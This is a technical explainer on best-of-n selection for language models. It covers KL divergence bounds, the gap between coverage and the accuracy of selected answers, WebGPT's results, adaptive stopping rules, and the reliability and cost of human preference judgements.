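The formula follows from how selection changes each response's probability. If a response outscores a share u of the base model's responses, it beats the other n − 1 candidates with probability u^(n−1). Any of the n candidates could be that response, so selection multiplies its probability by n·u^(n−1). The highest-scoring response becomes n times as likely. A response in the middle of the ranking becomes half as likely with 4 candidates and about 1/2,000 as likely with 16. The logarithm of the multiplier is log n + (n − 1) log u. Among selected responses, log u averages −1/n, so the logarithm of the multiplier averages log n − (n − 1)/n.

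| n | Win rate with an ideal scorer | Expected best Gaussian score, in standard deviations above the mean | KL formula, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 99.998% | 4.3 | 10.0 |

The last row uses the largest n that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tried in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. KL grows roughly with log n, so multiplying the number of candidates by ten adds only about 2.3 nats.

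Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula for KL divergence from the base model, log n − (n − 1)/n, is an upper bound, although several earlier papers had treated it as exact. Its derivation assumes that the n candidates all differ. If the base model has only two equally likely answers, selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the true KL never exceeds 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 3.2 nats at n = 64 and keeps growing with n. If a model chooses among L equally likely responses, the true KL levels off once n reaches about L.

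The formula is close to the true KL when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the candidates. This should usually hold for responses of a paragraph or more, because even a small change in wording makes a different response. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose at around 20 candidates. Studies that used it to plot quality against KL therefore sometimes made best-of-n look worse than it is, and never better, since the same quality may have required less movement away from the base model.

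Scorers that produce many ties also limit how far best-of-n can move from the base model. Suppose a program only passes or fails each response, and 30% of the base model's responses pass. With a very large n, best-of-n returns a random passing response, and its KL divergence from the base model is log(1/0.3), or about 1.2 nats. More candidates can't raise it further, because all passing responses get the same score.

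### Finding a good answer among the candidates

Coverage is how much probability the base model gives to the good responses one hopes to find. If that probability is p for some prompt, all n candidates miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one is good with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 4% chance of solving it at least once in 4 attempts, 47% in 64 attempts and nearly 100% in 1,000. Researchers usually report coverage as the share of problems for which at least one of n candidates is correct.

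The formula applies to one prompt at a time. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that it overstates coverage if p is an average over problems of different difficulty. Suppose a model solves one problem 99% of the time and another 1% of the time. The average is 50%, so the formula predicts 94% coverage with four candidates. Actual coverage is 52%, because the model almost always solves the easy problem and almost never the hard one. With any number of candidates, coverage can't exceed the share of problems that the model is able to solve.

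A correct candidate helps only if the scorer selects it. Suppose a base model is right 30% of the time, and a scorer ranks a right response above a wrong one 70% of the time. With two candidates, both are right 9% of the time and exactly one is right 42% of the time, so at least one is right 51% of the time. When exactly one is right, the scorer selects it 70% of the time, so the user gets a right answer 38.4% of the time overall. If the scorer did no better than chance, the figure would be 30%, the same as with one candidate.

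*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation* (2026) recommends reporting coverage, the accuracy of the returned answers, and selection accuracy separately. In this example they are 51%, 38.4% and 75%, with selection accuracy counted only where at least one candidate is correct. Coverage alone gives the accuracy a system could reach with a perfect scorer.

In practice, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) can be much higher than the accuracy of the selected answers. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled 10,000 solutions to each of 128 mathematics problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. They tried selecting answers by majority voting and with reward models, and the accuracy of the method that improved most rose only from 40.5% to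 41.4%. With 100 samples, that method selected a correct answer for about half of the problems that had one (40.5/82.9), but with 10,000 it did so for only 42%. Correct answers are rare for the problems that need thousands of samples, so the method has to pick one from among many wrong ones.

Reward models have improved since then, but the gap remains. Yano and colleagues had six newer models, including four from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, choose from the same pools of 10,000 responses. Accuracy often rose more slowly than coverage, and sometimes leveled off or fell. Their theory shows why accuracy lags coverage even when the scorer is helpful. The chance of failure shrinks exponentially as n grows if the scorer is perfect, but only about as fast as a power of n if the scorer is imperfect and scores are Gaussian, even in the favorable case where the highest-scoring right responses eventually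 beat the highest-scoring wrong ones.

More votes only make majority voting more certain to return the model's most common answer, and Bay and Yearick found that the vote settles within a few dozen samples.

When a program can check the candidates, higher coverage directly produces more correct answers. Brown and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct 250 attempts at each software problem in SWE-bench Lite and checked them with unit tests. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that, in general, sampling supplies good candidates but not the information needed to recognize them. That information has to come from elsewhere, such as tests, a proof checker or a trained reviewer.

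### How much selection helped WebGPT

In the 2021 WebGPT project, OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" by searching the web and quoting what they found. Nakano and colleagues first trained the model to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser it used, then trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons between pairs of answers with references. They used the reward model both to train the language model further with reinforcement learning and to choose the best of 64 answers without further training.

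People preferred the best of 64 answers from a 175-billion-parameter model to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. They preferred answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning to those single answers 58% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rates correspond to score gaps of 0.75 and 0.32, so selection raised the score more than twice as much as reinforcement learning did. Combining the two was hardly better than selection alone.

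Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why selection did better than reinforcement learning. Selection uses far more computation per question. Web search is also unpredictable, and with 64 attempts the model can visit many more sites before the reward model judges the results afterward. The reward model had learned mainly from answers by the imitation-trained model and from selected answers, which may have made its scores more reliable for selection than for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also requires careful tuning, and it makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves less to choose from when the two methods are combined. So the result doesn't show that selection beats training in general.

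Answers chosen by an ideal scorer would have won 98.5% of comparisons at n = 64. Chance would give 50%, so selection gained 18 of the 48.5 percentage points available. The reward model's errors account for only part of the shortfall. WebGPT's labelers agreed on only 73% of comparisons, so answers chosen by a scorer that perfectly matched one labeler would still lose some comparisons judged by another. The 98.5% figure also assumes no ties, but labelers could rate two answers as equally good.

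People preferred the selected answers to answers written by the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

WebGPT also shows why KL is a poor way to compare selection with training. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning of the largest model at a KL of about 12 nats. Best-of-64 has a KL of at most 3.2 nats, yet it produced better answers. Gao and colleagues later found the same pattern in a controlled experiment and warned against using KL to compare how much different methods optimize. Training can change a model in many ways that increase the KL without affecting the reward. KL is still a useful measure of selection pressure within best-of-n.

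### More samples or a larger model

Instead of sampling 64 answers, a developer could use the same computation on a larger model. Nakano and colleagues varied both model size and the number of samples, and measured quality with a separate reward model. The efficient combinations included 4 samples from a model with 760 million parameters, 16 from one with 13 billion and 64 from one with 175 billion. Some selection was usually worth the extra computation, but a developer with more computation available did best by increasing both model size and the number of samples, rather than by taking thousands of samples from the smallest model.

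Brown and colleagues similarly compared versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, so one response from the larger model takes about as much computation as nine from the smaller one. With equal computation, the small model had higher coverage on three sets of mathematics problems, while the large model was almost always better on competitive programming. Nine attempts don't help much when the small model has almost no chance of solving a problem.

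Prices can favor small models even more. In 2024, five attempts per problem with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total. One attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. These models and prices are out of date, but a more lasting weakness is that the comparison counts a problem as solved if any of the five attempts passed the benchmark's tests. A programmer without such tests would have to find the working attempt some other way, which isn't necessary when buying a single attempt from the stronger model, and a weak scorer could wipe out the advantage.

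### Choosing n for each prompt

With a fixed n, the system generates the same number of responses for every prompt, even if an early one is excellent or all of them are poor. An adaptive method uses the scores so far to determine whether another response is worth the extra compute.

Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat deciding when to stop generating responses as a version of Pandora's Box, a classic problem in which a person pays to open boxes containing unknown rewards and may keep the best one. If all the boxes have the same known distribution, the optimal rule is to stop at the first reward above a fixed threshold. The threshold is the reward at which the expected improvement from opening one more box equals the cost of opening it.

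Suppose we value a response by the share of the base model's responses that it outscores, and subtract 0.001 for each response we sample. If the best response so far has value τ, one more sample raises the best value by (1 − τ)²/2 on average. This equals 0.001 at τ = 0.955, so we should stop at the first response in the top 4.5%. That takes about 22 samples on average, and the returned response outscores 97.8% of the base model's responses on average. Best-of-n with a fixed n needs about 44 candidates to reach the same average.

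Real systems save less, because they don't know the distribution of scores for a new prompt and must estimate it from the scores seen so far. Kalayci and colleagues' method starts with an optimistic estimate of the threshold and lowers it as more scores come in. On two collections of chat prompts, it matched the reward of fixed best-of-n with 15% to 35% fewer responses. *BEACON* (2025) uses a related rule that stops early when a prompt's scores are similar and continues when they vary, since a much better response may still turn up.

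These methods save computation but can make the user wait. A server with enough capacity can generate 40 responses in parallel, whereas drawing 20 one after another takes about 20 times as long as drawing one. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, November 2026) therefore allows at most two batches. The program generates a first batch and records the best score and the time taken. It then weighs the expected gain from a second batch against the predicted computation and waiting time. A slow first batch is a sign that the server is busy and that the second will probably be slow too.

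If the best response so far outscores a share u of the base model's responses, the expected gain from N more is

N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1)

With N = 16, the gain is 0.051 if u is 0.90 but only 0.003 if u is 0.98. Suppose we subtract 0.001 for each response and 0.005 for each second of waiting, and we expect the second batch to take as long as the first. If the first batch took 2 seconds, the penalty for the second is 0.026, so it is worth drawing when u is 0.90. If the first batch took 10 seconds, the penalty is 0.066, which is larger than either gain, so the program should return the best response it has. In practice u is unknown, so the method predicts it from the scores in the first batch, using a model trained on other prompts.

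Jacobson and colleagues tested the method on scores from 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt collection, with simulated waiting times. When waiting carried no penalty, the method matched the reward of best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer responses. Knowing u exactly would have raised the reduction to 25%, and drawing one response at a time with full knowledge of the distribution would have raised it to almost 49%. Most of the possible reduction is therefore lost to the two-batch limit and to uncertainty about how good the first batch is.

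The benefit of measuring the waiting time depended heavily on the server. In the most favorable case, a batch's waiting time was proportional to its size, and one second of waiting counted as much as generating 100 responses. The method then cut the weighted total of computation and waiting by 28.2%, compared with 9.9% without the time measurement. When only part of the waiting time depended on batch size, which the authors expect on a typical server, the reduction was 2.6%, compared with a slight increase without the measurement. When waiting time didn't depend on batch size, the reduction was at most 0.5%. These results assume that waiting times vary a lot and that the first batch's waiting time predicts the second's almost perfectly, so the reductions could be smaller on a live server.

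Developers who process many prompts offline can also shift computation from prompts where more samples add little to prompts where they add more. Jacobson and colleagues describe a method, AdaBoN, that does this after generating a small first batch for every prompt. Another method, Speculative Rejection, scores partial responses and stops generating the low-scoring ones.

All of these methods measure success by the proxy reward. Matching the score of best-of-40 with less computation is useful only if that score reflects the quality of the response. A stopping rule based on a flawed scorer will stop at the first response that scores well because of the flaw.

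## How reliable human judges are

Most reward models learn from people's choices between responses, and researchers usually check the models' choices against people's choices too. But two people who compare the same responses often pick different ones, and the same person may pick differently a few days later. The implications for selection depend on how often these differences occur and why.

### Ways of asking for a judgement

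In the most common format, the pairwise comparison, a judge chooses between two responses. A judge of the train question would pick A over B and D over B. The two choices look the same in the data, although A is far better than B (a grade of 9 against 3) and D only slightly better (4 against 3). Some projects therefore also ask how much better the chosen response is. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had five options, from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

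If judges can't declare a tie, a judge who sees no difference has to pick a response anyway, and the data then record a preference the judge doesn't have. Allowing ties avoids this, but a tie can mean different things. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined 3,000 comparisons from LMArena, a public site where users compare the responses of two models. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts, probably because most models can answer them. A tie on one of these prompts means that both answers were good, while a tie on a hard prompt may mean that the user couldn't tell which answer was better.

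A ranking puts several responses in order. Ranking the four train candidates in the order A, D, B, C gives all six pairwise comparisons at once, and it can't contain a cycle. Like a plain comparison, it doesn't show how much better one response is than another. It also requires the judge to keep every response in mind, which is hard when each one is a page long.

A rating scores each response separately, so it can show how far apart the responses are and whether all of them are bad, but people use the numbers differently. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), a study of emotional text in several languages, three raters' average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. A 4 is therefore well above the first rater's average but below the second's. The range of the scale also matters. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that people and model judges agreed most on a scale from 0 to 5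 and least on one from 0 to 10, although people agreed closely with each other.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts rate Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and compare them in pairs. Fifteen experts judged 150 paintings, with five experts for each of three categories, on qualities such as composition and brush technique. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Each expert made 612 comparisons but only 50 ratings per quality, which gave the comparisons more chance to average out slips. However, the advantage remained when the researchers equalized the numbers. The advantage tended to be larger for the more subjective qualities.

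Comparisons are enough for best-of-n, but a developer who wants to discard every candidate when none is good enough needs ratings or a pass mark. Comparisons are also hard to make when a quality doesn't come in degrees. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) first asked people which of two replies was the more reasonable continuation of a conversation. People found it hard to rank one reasonable reply above another, so the final version asked only whether a reply was reasonable.

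### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of reliability is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which two judges give the same answer. This rate depends on how many answers the judges can choose from. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a 2023 study of chat responses in which people agreed about 63% of the time when ties counted as an answer, and about 81% when the researchers kept only cases where both picked a winner.

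Agreement can also be high just because one answer is very common. Suppose two judges check 100 responses for dangerous advice. Each flags five, but never the same five. They agree on 90 responses, yet they have not agreed on a single dangerous one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement rate with the rate expected if each judge gave out the same mix of answers at random:

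kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here each judge passes 95% of responses and flags 5%, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. The table compares this case with one where each judge flags half the responses.

| | Both pass | Both flag | Only one flags | Agreement rate | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags are rare | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |
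| Flags are common | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) lists the usual labels, which date from 1977: 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", and anything higher is "almost perfect". For pairwise comparisons without ties, where the better response is equally likely to appear on either side, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is twice the agreement rate, minus one. An agreement rate of 73% gives a kappa of 0.46.

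Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, corrected for chance, among any number of judges, even if some judges skipped items. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the answers were shuffled among the items. On a rating scale, it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

The choice of agreement measure can change the conclusion. *Two Emojis of Difference* first reported correlations of about 0.17 between its raters as low but positive agreement. Correlation ignores whether one rater scores everything higher than another, whereas alpha counts such differences, and it was only 0.014.

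Alpha can be low even when judges mostly agree, if they give nearly every answer the same score. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), three people rated 100 answers for faithfulness to their sources, and alpha was 0.01. Nearly all the answers were faithful and got nearly the same high score, so the scores varied too little for alpha to reflect the agreement. For two other qualities, where the same people's scores varied more, alpha was 0.50 and 0.60. An agreement rate and a chance-corrected measure such as alpha are therefore more informative together than either is alone.

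### How often people agree

In their 2020 project on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and that researchers agreed with each other on 73%. The margins of error (2 and 4 points) overlap, so this doesn't show that the labelers were better judges than the researchers. The researchers had also trained the labelers to share their view of a good summary and dismissed the lowest performers. Both figures exclude comparisons in which someone expressed indifference, which probably raises them.

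More expertise does not necessarily produce more agreement. In *GDPval* (2025), professionals compared work from their own occupations without knowing who or what had produced it. They spent an average of more than an hour on each comparison and agreed with each other 71% of the time.

People don't always agree with themselves either. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. Not all of the other 24 cases were reversals, because a change to "about the same" also counted as a mismatch. They repeated their preference in 74% of cases where they had first called one answer much better, and 59%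 where they had called it slightly better. With so few cases, this difference could be due to chance, though strong preferences should be more stable.

Nobody is better placed than users to decide which answer they prefer, yet a scorer that reproduced every choice from their first session would have matched only 68% of their choices from the second. Judgements that describe a text may be steadier. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then repeated some pairs after a delay with the order reversed. The ratings moved by 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Even a change that small could reverse a preference between two close candidates, so the two results are not directly comparable.

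People often disagree about whether either response is better. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, had six people compare 120 pairs of answers from six language models. They excluded one person who agreed with the others less than the others agreed among themselves, and the remaining five had an alpha of 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. Where both picked a winner, kappa averaged 0.68, which corresponds to about 84% agreement if chance agreement is 50%. Disagreements over ties do little harm to selection, because if one person prefers A and another has no preference, returning A suits both.

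Agreement looks much lower in a study by Subasic and colleagues, in which five people compared each of a language model's replies in a conversation with the reply in a human-written script. All five gave the same answer for about a quarter of the items, and the average kappa was 0.33. However, unanimity among five people is a demanding standard. If each person independently gave the usual answer to a yes-or-no question 84% of the time, all five would agree only 42% of the time. Two of the study's three questions also offered more than two answers.

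Human judges can agree almost perfectly when good and bad responses are easy to tell apart. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 responses from 0 to 100, and the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967. The responses came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and half of them were no longer than 77 characters. Many of the questions tested facts, mathematics or reasoning. Such a model probably gives some correct answers and many plainly wrong ones, which people can easily tell apart. A wide spread in quality also raises correlations, because small disagreements between judges matter less in comparison.

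*MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, reached 99.8% agreement by asking narrower questions. Experts decided whether a piece of work met each requirement on a list, and the researchers kept only substantive requirements about facts, numbers and structure. All three experts gave the same verdict on 99.7% of these requirements. Because such a list fixes the criteria beforehand, the judges don't have to weigh accuracy against brevity or tone. But it can't show which of two responses people would prefer if both meet every requirement.

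### What a majority vote can fix

If judges make mistakes independently, several of them together are more reliable than one. Suppose every comparison has one right answer and each judge finds it with probability q. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement rate of 73% then implies that each judge is right about 84% of the time. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

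q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 0.93

A majority of five would be right about 97% of the time. Data from Stiennon and colleagues provide a rough check on this calculation. A single labeler agreed with another labeler 72% of the time, and with a researcher equally often. From these rates, the calculation predicts that a majority of three labelers would agree with a researcher 78% of the time. The actual figure was 77% in the part of the data with enough repeated labels.

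A 73% agreement rate is also compatible with a much less reliable majority vote. Suppose half of the comparisons are easy and each judge gets them right 95% of the time, while the other half are hard and each judge gets them right two-thirds of the time. Two judges agree on 90.5% of the easy comparisons and 55.6% of the hard ones, which again averages 73%. A majority of three is then right only 87% of the time overall, and 74% of the time on the hard half. Extra votes help most on the hard comparisons, where an average over all comparisons overstates the majority's reliability.

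Judges can also make the same mistakes. A response that misleads one careful reader may mislead the next, and then agreement is high while everyone is wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this for nine model judges labeling 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

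k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent votes. For these nine, φ was 0.39 and the result was 2.2. Three people with equally correlated errors would be worth 1.7 votes. People may well be less alike than language models, but labelers who learned the task from the same instructions and examples will share some errors.

The assumption of a single right answer is harder to test, because the same equation also applies when judges make no mistakes and simply have different preferences. Suppose that for every pair, 84% of people prefer one response and 16% prefer the other. Two people picked at random will agree 73% of the time. A majority of three will choose the more popular response 93% of the time, which makes it a better estimate of what most people want. But a user in the 16% will still usually get the response they like less, and adding voters makes that more likely.

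### Carelessness, difficulty and differences in values

Judges can disagree because someone didn't read properly, because the two responses are hard to tell apart, or because they want different things. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that a single round of anonymous forced choices can't separate these explanations. If the votes on a pair split evenly, every judge may be guessing, half may firmly prefer one response and half the other, or all may consider it a tie and pick a side only because they have to.

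Researchers can measure how many judges have no preference by offering a tie option. They can measure how much of the disagreement between judges is lasting by asking the same judges to repeat their comparisons. The lasting part is the rate at which two judges disagree minus the rate at which one judge disagrees with their own earlier choice. If two judges disagree on 40% of comparisons and one judge changes sides on 15%, the lasting part is 25 percentage points. This calculation assumes that the second answer is a fresh judgement. Judges who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are, so the calculation will overstate the lasting disagreement.

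None of the studies above measured both rates on the same comparisons. Still, people's choices matched their own earlier ones 68% of the time after three days, so ordinary disagreement between people may not reflect different values. If people's own choices are that unstable, two people with identical tastes could easily disagree on a quarter of comparisons.

Carelessness is the easiest cause to observe directly. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) followed people's mouse movements as they compared responses and found that they tended to skip the later part, so they would miss an error there. Questions about that part would encourage people to finish reading. Researchers also insert attention checks, such as pairs of identical responses. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of its 972 main judgements because of failed checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behavior.

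Asking people to explain their choices is a weaker check than it seems. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare responses and then give reasons. In 200 cases, the page asking for reasons showed the response they had rejected, labelled as their choice. They didn't object in 91% of these cases, and some explained the merits of the response they had just rejected. Wu concludes that people construct preferences while judging rather than recalling a stable opinion. The experiment more firmly supports the narrower conclusion that a sensible explanation doesn't prove a choice was considered, since people may have trusted the page or not bothered to complain, and 40% of them showed some awareness of the swaps.

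Removing unreliable judges does not always help. Stiennon and colleagues found that dropping workers with low agreement rates did not improve their reward model. Someone who often disagrees with others may be careless, or may consistently hold a minority view. Removing people for contradicting themselves is safer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, did this with ratings of harmful content. Excluding the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by 13 points on a 100-point scale. These changes are large, but they don't establish that the new verdicts are better.

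Consistency checks also miss disagreements about what the question means. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one judge may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, even if each judge answers consistently. Clearer instructions would remove this kind of disagreement, and discussion can too. The researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed with each other. But people can give way in a discussion without being persuaded, so some of the increase in agreement may not reflect greater accuracy.

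The best evidence for real differences in taste comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). In two collections of comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, people favored opposite responses, with at least one clear preference, in 39% and 24% of pairs, respectively. *Diverging Preferences* also classifies the likely causes in a sample of these pairs from each collection, and a pair could have several. Different tastes in length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%, and factual errors or broken outputs in 14% and 24%.

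The researchers conclude from this that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. Their method can show that a pair offers something to disagree about, but not that each person would make the same choice again, because nobody judged the pairs twice. Someone with no settled view on length might choose the long response today and the short one next week, and the method would classify the pair the same way as if they had a stable preference.

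*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found a more systematic difference in MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of responses. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of pairs, counting ties as a label. Even when the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other, the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of pairs, which random mistakes are unlikely to explain fully. Both groups' labels produced the same ranking of the six language models in the data, because differences on single pairs largely cancel in an average. Best-of-n chooses a response separately for each prompt, so these differences can still change which response a user receives.

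How a developer should respond to disagreement between judges depends on its cause. Better checks help when judges are careless, and more votes or allowing ties help when the responses are hard to compare. When people want different things, the developer should find out what the particular user wants, for instance by asking whether the answer should be short.

### Why finalists are the hardest to judge

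Selection often leaves people with the hardest comparisons. When a developer uses a reward model to cut a large pool to two finalists, a person usually has to choose between responses of similar quality. If quality has a Gaussian distribution, two random candidates differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average. The average gap between the best two is smaller and shrinks as the pool grows. The last column of the table converts each average gap into the chance that a person prefers the better response, using the Bradley-Terry model and assuming that one standard deviation of quality is worth two points of score.

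| Pair | Average gap, in standard deviations | Chance of preferring the better one |
|---|---|---|
| Two random candidates | 1.13 | 91% |
| Best two of 4 | 0.73 | 81% |
| Best two of 16 | 0.48 | 72% |
| Best two of 64 | 0.38 | 68% |

Several studies found lower agreement when the responses were close in quality. Stiennon's researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time when comparing a model's summary with a human-written one, and about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries sampled from the same trained model, which is the kind of comparison best-of-n produces. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts compared long research answers from six systems, several of them similar in quality. Agreement was substantially higher when the analysis included only three systems, one good, one middling and one poor.

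Jha's results seem to contradict this, but they don't show how agreement changes with the gap in quality between the responses themselves. Expert and crowd majorities differed on 48% of pairs from closely matched models and 51% of pairs from widely separated ones. These groups are based on each model's average quality. A strong model and a weak one can both answer an easy question well, and two equally strong models can give one good and one bad response.

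Settling a close contest between two responses takes many votes. If 52% of people prefer one response, estimating that share to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 independent judgements. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that separating nearly equal language models also takes thousands of judgements. It also found that ties were most frequent where the margin was small, so discarding ties makes a close contest look easier to settle than it is.

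Choosing the wrong finalist does little harm when the two are almost equally good, but finalists with similar scores from a reward model can differ greatly in true reward. One may be correct while the other, like candidate C, scored well because it was long and warm. A person who checks the departure time has a good chance of noticing the difference.

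## What human judging costs and how it is rationed

People can find the best of n responses without a reward model by comparing them in pairs. A knockout takes the fewest comparisons. The loser of each comparison drops out and the winner goes on to the next round, so n − 1 comparisons leave a single winner. For 64 responses, that is 63 comparisons in six rounds. Comparing every response with every other takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 2,016.

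A knockout tournament needs reliable judges, because one wrong judgement can eliminate the best response. Suppose a judge picks the better response 84% of the time, the accuracy implied by a 73% agreement rate between judges if their errors are independent. The best of 64 responses then wins all six rounds with probability 0.84⁶, or 35%. Taking the majority of several votes in each match improves its chances but multiplies the cost.

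| Votes per comparison | Judgements for 64 responses | Chance that the best response wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 35% |
| 1 in the first three rounds, 5 in the last three | 91 | 54% |
| 3 | 189 | 65% |
| 5 | 315 | 82% |

Extra votes cost least in the last three rounds, which contain only 7 of the 63 comparisons. They probably also help most there, because the best response tends to meet weak opponents at first and close rivals at the end. The table uses 84% for every round, so it doesn't reflect this change in difficulty. It also counts any winner other than the best response as a failure, although the second-best of 64 may be nearly as good.

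If judges compare every pair of 64 responses, one wrong judgement makes the best response lose only one of its 63 comparisons, so it can still win the most. This takes 32 times as many judgements as a knockout with one vote per comparison. A developer can save reading time by having judges pick the best of four responses at a time. This takes 21 choices and 84 readings, compared with 126 readings for a knockout in pairs, but the judge has to keep four responses in mind at once.

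### Prices and times

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites a price of $0.67 for one human preference comparison, which Lee and colleagues had reported paying Google Cloud's annotation service in 2024. At this price, a knockout among 64 responses costs $42 per prompt, and comparing every pair costs $1,351.

Simpler judgements cost much less. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, hired six crowdworkers to label 5,000 German TikTok comments for hostility towards immigrants. The workers answered two yes-or-no questions about each comment. The work cost $416, or $0.083 per comment. Some comments received three or six labels, so the workers made 8,150 judgements, at about $0.05 each. They earned £9 an hour and were paid for about 11.5 seconds per judgement.

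That figure is a poor guide to the price of comparing responses. The typical comment in the collection was only 14 words long, while someone comparing two chatbot responses may have to read several paragraphs and check facts. Hakimi and colleagues paid about $16 per hour of work, including the platform's fee, so $0.67 buys two and a half minutes. If a comparison takes that long, a knockout among 64 responses requires more than two and a half hours of work. Even with 32 people judging in parallel, the six rounds would take 15 minutes, which is too slow for a chatbot but acceptable for building a training set.

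Experts can take far longer. The professionals in *GDPval* spent more than an hour on average comparing two pieces of work from their own occupation. At an assumed wage of $60 an hour, a knockout tournament among 64 pieces, which takes 63 comparisons, would cost at least $3,780 per task.

### When a reward model pays for itself

A reward model also needs human comparisons, but only once, for training. WebGPT trained its reward model on about 16,000. If people instead chose the best of n = 64 responses by direct knockout, each prompt would take 63 comparisons, so 16,000 judgements would cover about 254 prompts at one vote per comparison. Beyond that number of prompts, the reward model needs fewer human judgements, because it can score responses to any number of further prompts without new ones.

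| n | Judgements per prompt in a knockout | Cost per prompt at $0.67 each | Prompts at which 16,000 judgements run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | $2.01 | 5,333 |
| 16 | 15 | $10.05 | 1,067 |
| 64 | 63 | $42.21 | 254 |

At $0.67 each, 16,000 comparisons cost $10,720. A company that answers thousands of questions a day would recover this cost almost immediately. A team that wants the best of four drafts for 500 prompts needs only 1,500 human judgements, so training a reward model for that job alone would be wasteful.

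The calculation leaves out several costs and any difference in quality between the two methods. Training and running the reward model takes computation, and a change of base model may require new comparisons. A reward model can come close to the accuracy of a single labeler, as one did for Reddit summaries, but it can repeat the same mistake on every prompt. A developer who uses a freely available reward model pays for no comparisons but accepts the preferences of whoever labeled its training data.

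A developer can also combine the methods by having a reward model cut 64 candidates to four and people hold a knockout among those, which takes three human judgements per prompt. For 1,000 prompts, that makes 19,000 judgements, including the 16,000 used for training, while full knockouts would take 63,000. The 3,000 judgements on finalists cost about $2,000 more than relying on the reward model alone, and they give people a chance to catch its mistakes among those four.

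### Choosing which pairs to label

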